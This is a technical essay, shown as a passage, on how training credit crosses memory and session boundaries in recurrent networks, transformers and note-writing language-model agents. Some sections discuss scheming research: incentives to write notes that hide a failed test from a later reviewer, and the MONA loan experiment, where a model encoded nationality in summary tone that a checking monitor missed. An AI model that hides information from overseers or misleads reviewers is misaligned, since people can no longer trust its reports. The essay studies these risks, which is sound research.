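To test whether long horizons helped, they took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They conclude that training could assign credit over such periods. Most of that credit must have passed through the value estimate, because their algorithm blends actual rewards with value estimates, and the weight of an actual reward shrinks by about 5 per cent per step, falling to a third within three seconds.

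The result is weak evidence of how long the LSTM could remember. An action's consequences, such as gold collected or a building destroyed, persist in the game itself, and the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game at every step. The value estimate could therefore account for those consequences without using the hidden state. The reward also included points for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, which shortened the delay between action and reward. The longest horizon wasn't essential, since a second agent trained with horizons of at most 360 seconds won over 98 per cent of its games against the first agent's final version.

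OpenAI Five is a useful precedent for external memory because its actions changed something outside the network that it later observed. Rewards that came minutes later still trained those actions, even though the gradient was truncated to two seconds.

To stop this credit, a developer has to treat the end of the window as the end of the task and set the value beyond it to zero, including when training $V$. Algorithms that blend rewards with value estimates also use estimates from steps inside the window, and if those estimates predict rewards from later windows, credit still crosses the boundary.

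### Value sent back along memory reads

With a discount factor of 0.96 and 15 steps per second, a reward 30 seconds away counts for about a hundred-millionth of its value. A discount factor near 1 keeps the reward at full strength but also includes all the unrelated rewards in between, which add noise. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) calculates that when those unrelated rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the early update is inversely proportional to their variance.

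Their method, temporal value transport, skips the time in between. At each step, the agent stores a summary of its state in a new row of memory, and it later retrieves rows by their similarity to a query. A strong read of an old row suggests that the earlier moment matters now. When the strength of a read at time $t'$ passes a threshold, training changes the reward at the earlier time $t$ to

$$r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, V_{t'+1}$$

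where $w_{t'}[t]$ is the share of attention that the read gave to the row written at time $t$, $V_{t'+1}$ is the value estimate just after the read, and $\alpha$ is a separate discount. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the estimated value is 9 and the row received half of the attention, the earlier moment gains an artificial reward of 4.05, however long ago it was. The method excludes very recent moments, which ordinary discounting already covers.

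In one test, the agent could first find a coloured square in a two-room maze. It then spent 30 seconds collecting apples for reward, and finally had to choose the matching colour from four squares. When the apples were valuable, only the agent with value transport learned to look for the square. An otherwise identical agent without it wandered at random and did slightly better than chance at the end, because it sometimes saw the square by accident and remembered it. This second agent solved the task when the researchers started it directly in front of the square. It therefore could learn to use a memory without credit from the distant reward, but not to look for the information it would need later.

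Value transport also works when the memory isn't needed to choose the final action. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key, collect apples and then open a door. At the end, the agent should walk to the door whether or not it has the key, but having the key changes how much reward to expect. The agent therefore read its memory of the key to predict the reward, and that read sent value back to the moment it picked up the key. Credit can also cross several gaps in succession. In a longer version, the agent learned to fetch a key to open a door. Behind the door it saw a colour that it had to match in a still later phase.

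A read is only indirect evidence that a memory was useful. If the agent reads an irrelevant memory just before a reward, training reinforces whatever the agent was doing when it wrote that memory. On a set of tasks that didn't require long-range credit, value transport generally didn't hurt performance, though it did slightly worse on one.

Hung and colleagues used gradient windows as long as the whole episode in these experiments, so they tested the method against discounting and noise but not truncation. But the transported reward doesn't depend on a gradient from the read to the write. To apply the method across separately trained windows, a developer would have to keep the earlier window's data and a record of which memories the agent later read.

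### Auxiliary losses that improve memory locally

A developer who wants to keep the cut can instead give each window an additional task that rewards remembering. In *Learning Longer-term Dependencies in RNNs with Auxiliary Losses*, Trinh, Dai and colleagues (2018) trained LSTMs to classify images read one pixel at a time. At a random point in the sequence, a second network starts from the LSTM's current state and tries either to reconstruct a stretch of earlier pixels or to predict the pixels that follow. The second network's error trains the LSTM to keep information about the image, whether or not the classifier needs it.

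The researchers limited both the classification gradient and the auxiliary gradient to 300 steps. The handwritten digit images have 784 pixels each, and the CIFAR-10 colour images have 1,024. The table shows accuracy on new images.

| Training | Digits | Digits, pixels scrambled | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full BPTT | 98.3% | 89.4% | 58.8% |
| Truncated | 11.3% | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| Truncated, with reconstruction | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.9% |
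| Truncated, with prediction | 95.4% | 92.5% | 64.7% |
| Full BPTT, with reconstruction | 98.4% | 95.2% | 72.2% |

For unscrambled digits, the last 300 pixels are mostly blank background, so the truncated classification gradient reached almost nothing informative, and accuracy was close to chance. Reconstruction closed nearly the whole gap. On the other two tasks, truncated training with an auxiliary loss did better than full BPTT alone. Restored memory can't be the only reason, and Trinh and colleagues find that the auxiliary losses also make the network generalise better. Credit from the final classification still helped, adding about six percentage points on CIFAR-10 (last row).

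They then blocked the classification gradient from the LSTM completely, so that only the auxiliary loss shaped what it stored. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 per cent, accuracy was 37.7 per cent with reconstruction and 34.9 per cent with prediction. Replacing one long reconstruction with 20 short ones raised the reconstruction accuracy to about 41 per cent, but using 200 very short ones lost almost all of that gain.

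Reconstruction doesn't carry credit back across the boundary, because the LSTM receives no information about whether a stored detail later helped. The LSTM therefore can't favour the details that will matter, and may use limited memory on ones that never do. Prediction is equally safe only if the target pixels lie inside the same window. If a session's training included predicting the next session's contents, data from beyond the boundary would shape what the system writes, even without any later reward.

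## From hidden state to notes in an external memory

In an AI system with an external memory, notes take the place of the carried state, and the session that of the window. Before researchers trained language models to write such notes, they built transformers that store their own past activations and read them back with the gradient stopped.

### Caches read with the gradient stopped

A transformer that trains on separate segments of text resembles a recurrent network with a reset at every window, since nothing from one segment reaches the next. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, store the hidden states of each segment and let the next segment attend to them. At each layer, the new segment works with the joined sequence

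$$\tilde h_{\text{new}} = \big[\,\mathrm{SG}(h_{\text{old}}) \circ h_{\text{new}}\,\big]$$

where SG is a stop-gradient and $\circ$ places one sequence after the other. The new segment supplies the queries, and both segments supply the keys and values. Training therefore adjusts how the model reads the old states, but gives the old segment no credit for having computed something useful.

Dai and colleagues compare their scheme to truncated BPTT but note that it stores a whole sequence of states, while truncated BPTT carries only the last one. Each layer reads the old states of the layer below, so information moves up one layer with every segment it crosses. This limits the longest possible dependency to a length proportional to the number of layers times the segment length. By their measure, the model learned dependencies 80 per cent longer than recurrent networks did and 450 per cent longer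 than ordinary transformers did. The cache and a new way of encoding positions together produced this gain.

Training still assigns credit within each segment, rewarding every position for computing states that later positions can use. These states are probably useful to the next segment too, just as a rule learned inside a window can work beyond it.

Transformer-XL discards its oldest states, but Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019), in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, compress them into a smaller set. Compression is a write to memory whose value only appears later. The researchers compared several ways of training the compression on Wikipedia text. Using BPTT to train the compression network on the later prediction loss gave 0.996 bits per character. Averaging, which needs no training, did better, at 0.982. The best result, 0.973, came from a local loss that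 is low when attention over the compressed states gives the same output as attention over the originals.

The local loss uses what the model reads now as a guide to what will be useful later. Direct credit from later predictions produced the worst result. Rae and colleagues note that such credit requires backpropagation over long stretches when the memories are old, which may be why it worked poorly. The differences are small and come from one dataset, but they show that restoring credit doesn't always improve what the model writes to memory.

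*Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) describes a model whose memory is closer to a file of notes. The model stores keys and values from earlier text in a memory that passes no gradient back, and it looks up only the entries that best match the current query. Wu and colleagues found that performance improved steadily as the memory grew to 262,000 tokens.

Whether to cut the gradient is a design choice in all three models. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (2022), which builds on the code of Transformer-XL, passes a few memory vectors from each segment to the next and lets the gradient flow through them.

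### Text has no derivative to stop

Notes extend this sequence of designs from activations to text:

| Role | Recurrent network | Neural cache | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the boundary | hidden state | stored activations | notes |
| Unit of training | window | segment | session |
| Write | state update | forward pass over the segment | sampling the words of a note |
| Read | next state update | attention to the cache | retrieving the note into the context |
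| What cuts credit | stop-gradient | stop-gradient | leaving later rewards out of the return |

The last row differs because a language model samples its notes word by word. A small change in the parameters changes the probability of each word, but the sampled word is a discrete choice, such as "passed" or "failed". The chain rule requires a derivative at every step, and sampling a word doesn't provide one. Ordinary backpropagation from the next session therefore stops at the note, even without a stop-gradient.

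Reinforcement learning gets around this by differentiating the probability of the note instead of its content. Let $\pi_\theta(m)$ be the probability that the model writes note $m$, and $R(m)$ the average return that follows. The expected return is the sum of $\pi_\theta(m)R(m)$ over all possible notes. Since the derivative of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the derivative of its logarithm, the gradient is

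$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,R(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m)\,\big]$$

(Later actions that depend on the same parameters contribute similar terms.) The only derivative here is of the note's log-probability, which the training algorithm can compute entirely within the session that produced the note. The return is just a number that multiplies this derivative, and it can include anything the note influenced, such as the result of tomorrow's session or a user's rating next week.

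If the return for a note includes rewards from later sessions, credit crosses the session boundary through the return rather than through a derivative, so a stop-gradient doesn't block it. To block it, a developer has to exclude those rewards from that return, along with any value estimate that predicts them.

### A note that pays off tomorrow

Suppose writing a note reduces the reward in the current session by 0.1, for example because it takes time, and adds a reward of 1 in the next session. Not writing it changes neither reward. The model writes the note with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a single parameter called a logit.

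The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if the model writes the note and $-p$ if it doesn't. Averaging over both cases gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,\big(R_{\text{write}} - R_{\text{skip}}\big)$$

At $p=0.5$ the first factor is 0.25. Training raises the return here, so it moves $z$ in the direction of the gradient.

| Rewards that count | Return after writing | Gradient on the logit |
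|---|---|---|
| Both sessions | 0.9 | +0.225 |
| First session only | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| First session only, and the note also earns 0.3 there | 0.2 | +0.05 |

In the first case, training makes the note more likely, although no gradient runs from the second session to the first. In the second case, the training signal reflects only the downside of taking notes, so the model gradually stops taking them. In the third, the note also helps within its own session, perhaps as a plan that the model consults an hour later. The next session then gets a useful note, even though training gives no credit for its use there.

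The choice of return also affects what the notes contain. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a full record of its work or one that leaves out a failed test. Both get the same reward in the first session, but the incomplete record leads to 0.2 more reward in the second because a reviewer there finds nothing to object to. The gradient towards the incomplete record is $0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$ if rewards from both sessions count, and zero if only the first session's reward counts. Excluding later rewards therefore removes the incentive to mislead the next session's reviewer, along with the incentive to write honest notes that help the next session.

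### Agents that learn to write memory from outcomes

Most research on trained memory aims to carry credit from later outcomes back to the notes. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to answer questions about documents much longer than its context window. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time, with each chunk in a separate conversation, so it cannot look back at earlier text. After each chunk it rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers from the question and the memory alone.

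For each question, the training algorithm samples a group of attempts and scores each one 1 or 0 for its final answer. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and the algorithm applies that advantage to every word the model wrote in every conversation of the attempt. If three of four attempts fail, all memory updates in the successful one get +0.75 and all updates in the others get −0.25. The final answer therefore affects the training of even the first memory, although no gradient passes between conversations.

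The training documents were about 60,000 tokens long, so the model updated its memory about 12 times per document. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 81 per cent of questions correctly at 7,000 tokens and 72 per cent at 3.5 million, after some 700 updates. A model of the same size built for contexts of a million tokens fell from 62 per cent at 7,000 tokens to zero at 896,000. Yu and colleagues also placed one important group of facts at the start of the document and another at the end. Accuracy was about as high as with random placement, so the model had kept the early facts through every update.

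Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure beat the plain model, but its accuracy dropped substantially as documents grew longer. Training made the memory much more robust to length. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of assigning credit to the writes, because training also improved how the model read its memory and composed its answer.

*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to conversations in which a user reveals a problem bit by bit. At each turn the model sees the question, one new piece of information and its own memory of at most 256 tokens, which it then rewrites. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn gets the same advantage. Luo and colleagues chose not to reward each turn separately because there is no single correct memory to compare with. On school mathematics problems, accuracy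 rose from 20 to 80 per cent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 37 to 88 per cent for one with 4 billion.

They also trained models that could see the whole conversation. The memory-trained models did better by 15 to 36 percentage points even when both kinds of model saw the full history during the test. Since no memory was in use during that test, part of what they learned must be a better way of reasoning step by step. But on harder problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 55 to 29 per cent when two irrelevant passages appeared between turns, no better than before training.

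Giving every write the same credit makes the policy gradient noisy but does not in itself bias it. With a single final reward, the exact policy gradient multiplies the log-probability gradient of every write by the same return, and the contributions of irrelevant writes cancel over many samples. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) argues that a shared score rewards useless writes and penalises good ones that happen to accompany a mistake. It adds that all attempts in a small group often get the same score, which makes the advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from them. For example, if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, all four attempts in a group fail about 66 per cent of the time.

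### Separate credit for each write

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, try to separate the quality of an agent's notes from luck. Their agent searches for information with tools and rewrites a compressed memory at every step. When it fails, the final score cannot show whether a search returned false evidence that the agent recorded faithfully, or whether the agent dropped a fact that the search had found.

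HiMPO keeps the shared credit for the final result and adds a second signal for the words of the memory. After each write, it measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with the new memory and with the old one, keeping the rest of the context the same. If the average log-probability per word is −2.0 with the old memory and −1.2 with the new one, the write's raw score is +0.8. A memory that faithfully repeats a false search result changes this probability very little, because the search result is in the context both times. The method then compares the score with those of other attempts at the same step. It gives the result more weight if the model, given the correct answer, assigns a higher probability to a well-scoring memory than to the other attempts' memories, or a lower probability to a poorly scoring one.

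Some notes become useful only in combination with later ones, so HiMPO can also pass credit backwards:

$$\tilde A_t = \alpha A_t + (1-\alpha)\tilde A_{t+1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, three successive writes with scores of 0, 0 and 1 end up with 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The calculation has the same form as the backward recursion of BPTT, but a fixed factor replaces the derivative $B_{t+1}$. An earlier write therefore gets a share of the credit whether or not it contributed to the later one.

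On a search benchmark, HiMPO raised F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, from 37.6 to 40.2 compared with MemPO, an earlier method that also rewards memory separately. Exact matches rose from 29.4 to 31.6 per cent. A further experiment removed parts of the method one after another and measured exact matches, averaged over three question-answering tasks:

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
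|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.1% | 49.8% |
| Without backward credit and a related safeguard | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| Also without the weighting by hindsight | 33.5% | 47.3% |
| Shared credit for the final result only | 31.2% | 43.1% |

This comparison is better evidence than MemAgent's that credit for individual writes matters, because all versions started from the same model and differed only in how they trained the memory's words. But HiMPO's estimate of each write's value is rough. Yan and colleagues undid individual writes in finished attempts by replacing a memory with its previous version. Undoing the write with the highest estimated value lowered F1 by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random write. Across all writes, the correlation between estimated value and actual effect was only 0.16.

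HiMPO's extra signal would leak credit between sessions if the correct answer came from a later session than the note. A developer could exclude every later reward from the return and still train the note to make that later answer more probable.

### Rewards across real sessions

The conversations in MemAgent all belong to one question, so its boundaries separate contexts within a task. Other researchers train memories for conversations that span many sessions, where the delay is much longer. *MemBuilder* (2026) criticises earlier methods for giving a single reward at the end of dozens of sessions. Its method tests the memory after each session, using questions written in advance, and rewards that session's writes for correct answers. If the questions only concern what has already happened, this works like the reconstruction losses for recurrent networks and sends no credit back from later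 sessions.

*TRUSTMEM* (2026) combines a check of each memory update with a reward for answering questions from the finished memory. The check is local, but the reward reaches every update that built the memory. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* also combines both kinds of credit. It rewards a write for keeping the stored fact recoverable and adding nothing irrelevant, and also for storing evidence that later answers use.

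*Memory-R2* (2026) identifies a further problem when attempts no longer share the same memory. If two attempts write different notes in session 1, they start session 2 with different memories, so a difference in their session 2 scores may come from the old notes rather than the new ones. The paper therefore combines a global comparison of attempts with a local one.

All these researchers aim to assign credit from later sessions more accurately. A developer who wants to cut off that credit can use only part of their work, mainly the tests that score a note by its own session.

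### Where an episode ends

The agents above also show that a boundary in the software need not be a boundary for training. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that seems natural to the developer, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of its actions. In MemAgent, one might call each conversation an episode, since it has its own context and no gradient leaves it. But the incentivized episode is the whole document, because the final score trains every conversation.

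Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. This has the same structure as the choice about the note. If both options are equally likely, the gradient towards giving is $-0.25$ when only the current day counts and $+2.25$ when both days count. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained with policy gradients learned to keep the point.

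Training does not reinforce generosity, even if generous agents do better over time because they keep receiving 10 points from the day before. Today's gift arrives whatever the agent does today, so averaged over many samples it favours neither action and gives today's choice no credit. Yesterday's choice gets no credit either, because the return for that day ended before the gift arrived.

The result depends on the algorithm. Some agents in the same experiments used Q-learning, which learns an estimate of each action's value, and cooperated almost 90 per cent of the time even though the algorithm was set to ignore rewards from future days. Choosing among trained models can also extend the incentivized episode. Carlsmith therefore recommends examining the details of each training process and running experiments.

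In the note-writing example, one such experiment would replace the later reward of 1 with a penalty of 1 and leave the first session unchanged. The gradient stays at −0.025 if only the first session counts, but falls from +0.225 to −0.275 if both count. A change in how often the model writes the note would show that the second session affects training, even if nobody can find the path.

A model could pass this test and still have goals that extend to later sessions. Carlsmith points out that training on ten-minute episodes could produce a model whose goal is to get as many gold coins as possible over all time, if pursuing that goal works just as well within the ten minutes. The cut removes direct pressure towards long-term goals, but a model can acquire them in other ways.

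### Differences between notes and hidden states

A developer can read a note and correct or delete it before the next session, whereas a hidden state is a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. In the two-window example, the read had to be trained to interpret the written number. A note in plain English already has a meaning that another model, or the same model after further training, can use. This makes it easier to keep the writing fixed and train only the reading. However, a readable note can still omit something or mislead.

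Notes in files are retrieved selectively, so a note can sit untouched for 300 sessions and then decide the outcome of the next one, whereas a fact in a recurrent network has to survive every update. Breadcrumbs therefore have to help only once, in the session that writes them. But the guarantee that truncation bias stays small requires influence to fade with distance, and a stored note's influence depends on whether something retrieves it. MemAgent and the model of Luo and colleagues instead rewrite their whole memory at each step, so they can lose a fact at any step, as a recurrent network can.

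Notes also have no fixed lifetime. Unlike a hidden state, which disappears when its sequence ends, a file lasts until someone deletes it, perhaps through several generations of models. Counting rewards from the next ten sessions would still leave out a note's later effects. If the note helps for those ten sessions and causes greater harm afterwards, the estimate could have the wrong sign, which is the influence-balancing problem on a scale of weeks or months.

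Only the network writes to its hidden state, but users, tools and other AI systems may all write to a shared store. Cutting credit in one model's training does not affect what the others write or how their developers reward them. Having several writers also makes it harder to judge a note by its results, as in HiMPO's example of a memory that faithfully records false evidence from a search.

Finally, unlike a recurrent network, which starts with random weights, a language model doesn't have to learn from scratch that storing information is useful. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters to use ordinary files as memory and rewarded them for success at the task. The 4-billion-parameter model had the highest average success rate across the paper's four test environments, ahead of systems with purpose-built memory tools. The paper attributes this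 advantage to a preference for file operations acquired in pretraining. The memories lasted for only one episode, so the result doesn't show whether models would write equally useful notes for later episodes.

A pretrained model may already write notes, so cut training may only need to preserve that habit. If the model in the example already writes its note 90 per cent of the time and only the first session counts, the gradient is $0.09 \times (-0.1) = -0.009$, about a third as strong as at 50 per cent. The habit would erode slowly, and an immediate benefit of more than 0.1 would maintain it. It is less certain that the notes would be good, since MemAgent's untrained version also wrote a memory after every chunk and still lost much of its accuracy on long documents.

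## Ways credit reaches memory writes without a gradient across the boundary

If a developer leaves later rewards out of a note's return, that closes the most direct route for credit between sessions. Other routes don't depend on the return, and some don't depend on the training algorithm either. For example, someone may compare several versions of a model and keep the one that did best over a month of use.

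### What counts as a leak

A credit leak occurs when an update to how a model writes notes depends on how its earlier notes affected a later loss or reward. Replacing one set of weights with another counts as an update. If reading and writing share weights, learning to read old notes also changes how the model writes new ones. This side effect is not a leak, because it doesn't depend on whether the old notes helped.

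A bonus in the later session can tell the two apart. Let $m$ be the note that session 2 receives and $a$ what the model does there. Add to session 2's reward a bonus $b(m)$ that depends only on the note. If training credits only session 2's own actions with that reward, the bonus adds the following to the policy gradient for any given note:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid m)\,b(m)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid m) = b(m)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid m) = 0$$

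The result is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. So the bonus changes nothing on average unless some route connects session 2's reward to the writing of $m$. For a hidden state behind a stop-gradient, the bonus is a constant, so its gradient is zero.

A developer can run this as an experiment by choosing a harmless feature that some notes already have, such as ending with the date, and giving the bonus in session 2 whenever the received note has it, without telling the model. If the feature becomes more common than in otherwise identical runs without the bonus, credit has leaked. The experiment has to cover the whole process, including the choice of the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). Turning a later reward into a penalty, as in the note-writing example, is a less specific test because it also changes what session 2 learns to do, and shared weights can pass that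 change on to the writing.

By this definition, useful notes are not evidence that credit has leaked across the boundary. Breadcrumbs don't leak credit, because a model that writes a plan because it helps an hour later in the same session would write it just as often without tomorrow's bonus. Untrained storage has no update through which credit could leak. Rules learned inside a window don't leak credit either. Mamba-2 retrieved a number from 256,000 tokens back using a rule it had learned within 2,048 tokens.

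However, a designer has to choose the fixed rule for untrained storage. If the designer tries ten rules and keeps the one with the best later recall, recall determines what the system writes.

### Selection over many sessions

Suppose training with credit cut at the session boundary produces two checkpoints. One writes a note in 40 per cent of sessions and the other in 60 per cent. As before, a note lowers the current session's reward by 0.1 and raises the next session's reward by 1.

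| Checkpoint | Average effect within the session | Average effect over both sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 40% of the time | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| Writes 60% of the time | −0.06 | +0.54 |

A developer who compares checkpoints on single sessions keeps the one that writes less to memory, but would keep the one that writes more if they compared results over pairs of sessions. Choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) by long-run results also favors note-taking, if some of those settings happen to preserve it.

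A single choice of this kind has little influence. It can only select from existing variants, and picking one of 16 checkpoints conveys at most four bits of information, while a gradient adjusts every parameter at every update. Carlsmith likewise expects that such outer loops of selection may exert much less pressure than gradient descent, depending on the details. The pressure grows if selection is repeated during training.

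### Cooperating with one's later self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, measured how repeated selection affects learners that are supposed to ignore the future. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the learner would learn that behaviour given enough training. Their tests check whether a present incentive stays hidden, meaning unrevealed.

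The main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. Its reward at each step is:

| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it has the same structure as writing a note. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The agent gets no information about its situation, and a single number determines how likely it is to defect. It passes the test if it mostly defects, since its training is meant to count only the current reward.

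Agents trained with an ordinary policy gradient almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent and randomly changes the learners' hyperparameters. Learners were ranked only by their reward at the last step of each interval. With large populations, the agents now often failed by learning to cooperate, although the reward and the inner training rule had not changed. Failures became more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners to copy, and with shorter intervals, which make selection more frequent.

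A supervised version gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error, but makes the other number perfectly predictable at the next step. Plain gradient descent kept the prediction low, while population-based training often raised it.

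One explanation is that selection optimises over a longer horizon than the inner training does. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised total reward over an interval. With this gradient, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training also produced cooperation with one-step intervals, where selection depends only on the current reward.

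### Credit for inherited benefits

Krueger and colleagues' explanation for the one-step result is correlation. An agent that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated a step ago too, and is now receiving the benefit. If it cooperates with a steady probability $c$, its average reward is

$$c - \tfrac12 c - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12(c-1)$$

At $c=0.9$ this is −0.05, and at $c=0.1$ it is −0.45. Ranking agents by a single reward therefore favours the cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the reward at that step.

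The paper illustrates this with five agents that always cooperate and get 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it gets 0.5 once, and selection copies it. At the next step, it gets −0.5 because of its own earlier defection. If we follow the payoffs a few steps further, both the defector and its copy fall below the remaining cooperators, and selection replaces them.

Correlation can also mislead a single learner, which explains the Q-learning agents mentioned earlier that cooperated although they ignored future rewards. These agents usually took the action with the higher estimated immediate reward and chose at random 10 per cent of the time. If both previous actions were equally common, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent mostly defects after defecting, which pulls the estimate for defecting down, and mostly cooperates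 after cooperating, which keeps the estimate for cooperating near 0. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed at about −0.07 and the agent kept cooperating. This persisted in runs extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

The failure occurred in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without that setup, the agent always learned to defect, so the experiment doesn't show that such failures are common.

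The same error can arise with notes. Suppose half the training data come from a checkpoint that writes notes 90 per cent of the time, and half from one that writes them 10 per cent of the time. Each session inherits whatever the same checkpoint wrote in the previous session.

| In this session, the model | Sessions that began with a note | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a note | 82% | 0.72 |
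| Wrote none | 18% | 0.18 |

Writing appears to raise the session's reward by 0.54 but actually lowers it by 0.1. A learner that compares average rewards with and without writing will reinforce note-taking because of benefits that came from earlier notes. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring sessions would make the same mistake. An ordinary policy gradient avoids it if all the data come from the current model, or if the algorithm corrects for which checkpoint produced each session. Comparing only sessions that began with the same memory also works, because writing then lowers the reward by 0.1 in every comparison. *Memory-R2* compares attempts locally for a related reason, although it aims to improve credit assignment rather than cut it.

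### Swapping contexts

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies of the environment, each learner moves to a different copy after every step. Cooperating then raises the score of the competitor that arrives next, so selection no longer favours the cooperator.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction test, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without population-based training. It also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in every run. The main exception was the smallest population, where ten agents with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

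Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. Users become more interested in the topics they are shown, and those who like what they see return more often. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by making its users more predictable. Population-based training made 20 recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed their users' interests faster and further. Swapping didn't noticeably reduce this effect. The researchers believe swapping doesn't suit this simulation because the user populations drift apart, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

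The equivalent for notes would be to have each model in a population read notes that another model wrote. Selecting models by later results would then no longer favour the model that wrote a good note. But notes about one user's project are of little use to a model working on someone else's, so swapping notes would probably run into the same difficulty as in the news simulation. Ranking the models on single sessions that all begin with the same prepared memory would be simpler.

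### Boundaries that sometimes move

Credit also leaks if training sometimes treats two sessions as one. A long task may exceed the context limit and continue in a new session under a shared final score, or a user may rate Monday's work only after seeing Tuesday's. Suppose this happens to a fraction $q$ of session pairs, and the model cannot tell which ones. A note that costs 0.1 and later yields 1 then has an expected incentive of

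$$(1-q)(-0.1) + q(-0.1+1) = -0.1 + q$$

Training reinforces writing once $q$ exceeds 10 per cent. For a model that writes the note half the time, the gradients are:

| Share of pairs trained jointly | Expected incentive | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| 5% | −0.05 | −0.0125 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | +0.1 | +0.025 |
| 100% | +0.9 | +0.225 |

In general, the threshold is the immediate reward lost by writing the note divided by the later reward it adds. A note that loses no immediate reward has a threshold of zero. In the earlier example, leaving out a failed test didn't change the first session's reward and added 0.2 to the second's. With a fraction $q$ of joint pairs, the gradient towards the incomplete record is $0.05q$, which is positive however small $q$ is. Occasional joint training might therefore be too rare to sustain careful records that reduce immediate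 reward, but still reinforce misleading ones.

The bonus experiment can estimate $q$. If the model produces the rewarded feature with probability $p$, each unit of bonus adds $q\,p(1-p)$ to the gradient on that feature's logit. But $q$ no longer describes the model's situation if the model can tell which pairs share a score, because it can then learn to write for later sessions only in those pairs. An experiment on separately trained sessions would miss this.

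### Cutting credit between an agent's steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, measured the effect of such a cut on language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method developed at Google DeepMind. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want and that only work together. At each step $i$, in situation $s_i$, training favours the action $a$ that maximises

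$$r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval estimates how useful the step will be later, but the overseer has to make that estimate without observing what the step leads to. Earlier steps still shape later ones, as with carried state, but later rewards don't train earlier steps.

The experiment closest to written notes uses loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only that summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality every time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relies on cash flow alone can average 0.4.

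Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards, so the methods differed only in whether the decision's reward also trained the summary. With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 because it had learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A second model that checked the summaries for references to nationality almost never flagged any. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored close to 0.4 and the swap made no difference.

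The researchers also gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini to see whether it could use the hints. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well as the trained model, so the tone was influencing any reader. Later the trained model pulled ahead, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that its summaries and decisions had become coordinated. This gap alone doesn't establish a private code, because the MONA model also did much better than the untrained copy, having learned to make good decisions from neutral summaries. But together with the results from swapping nationalities, it suggests that a writer trained with credit from the reader can learn to hide information that only its later self fully understands.

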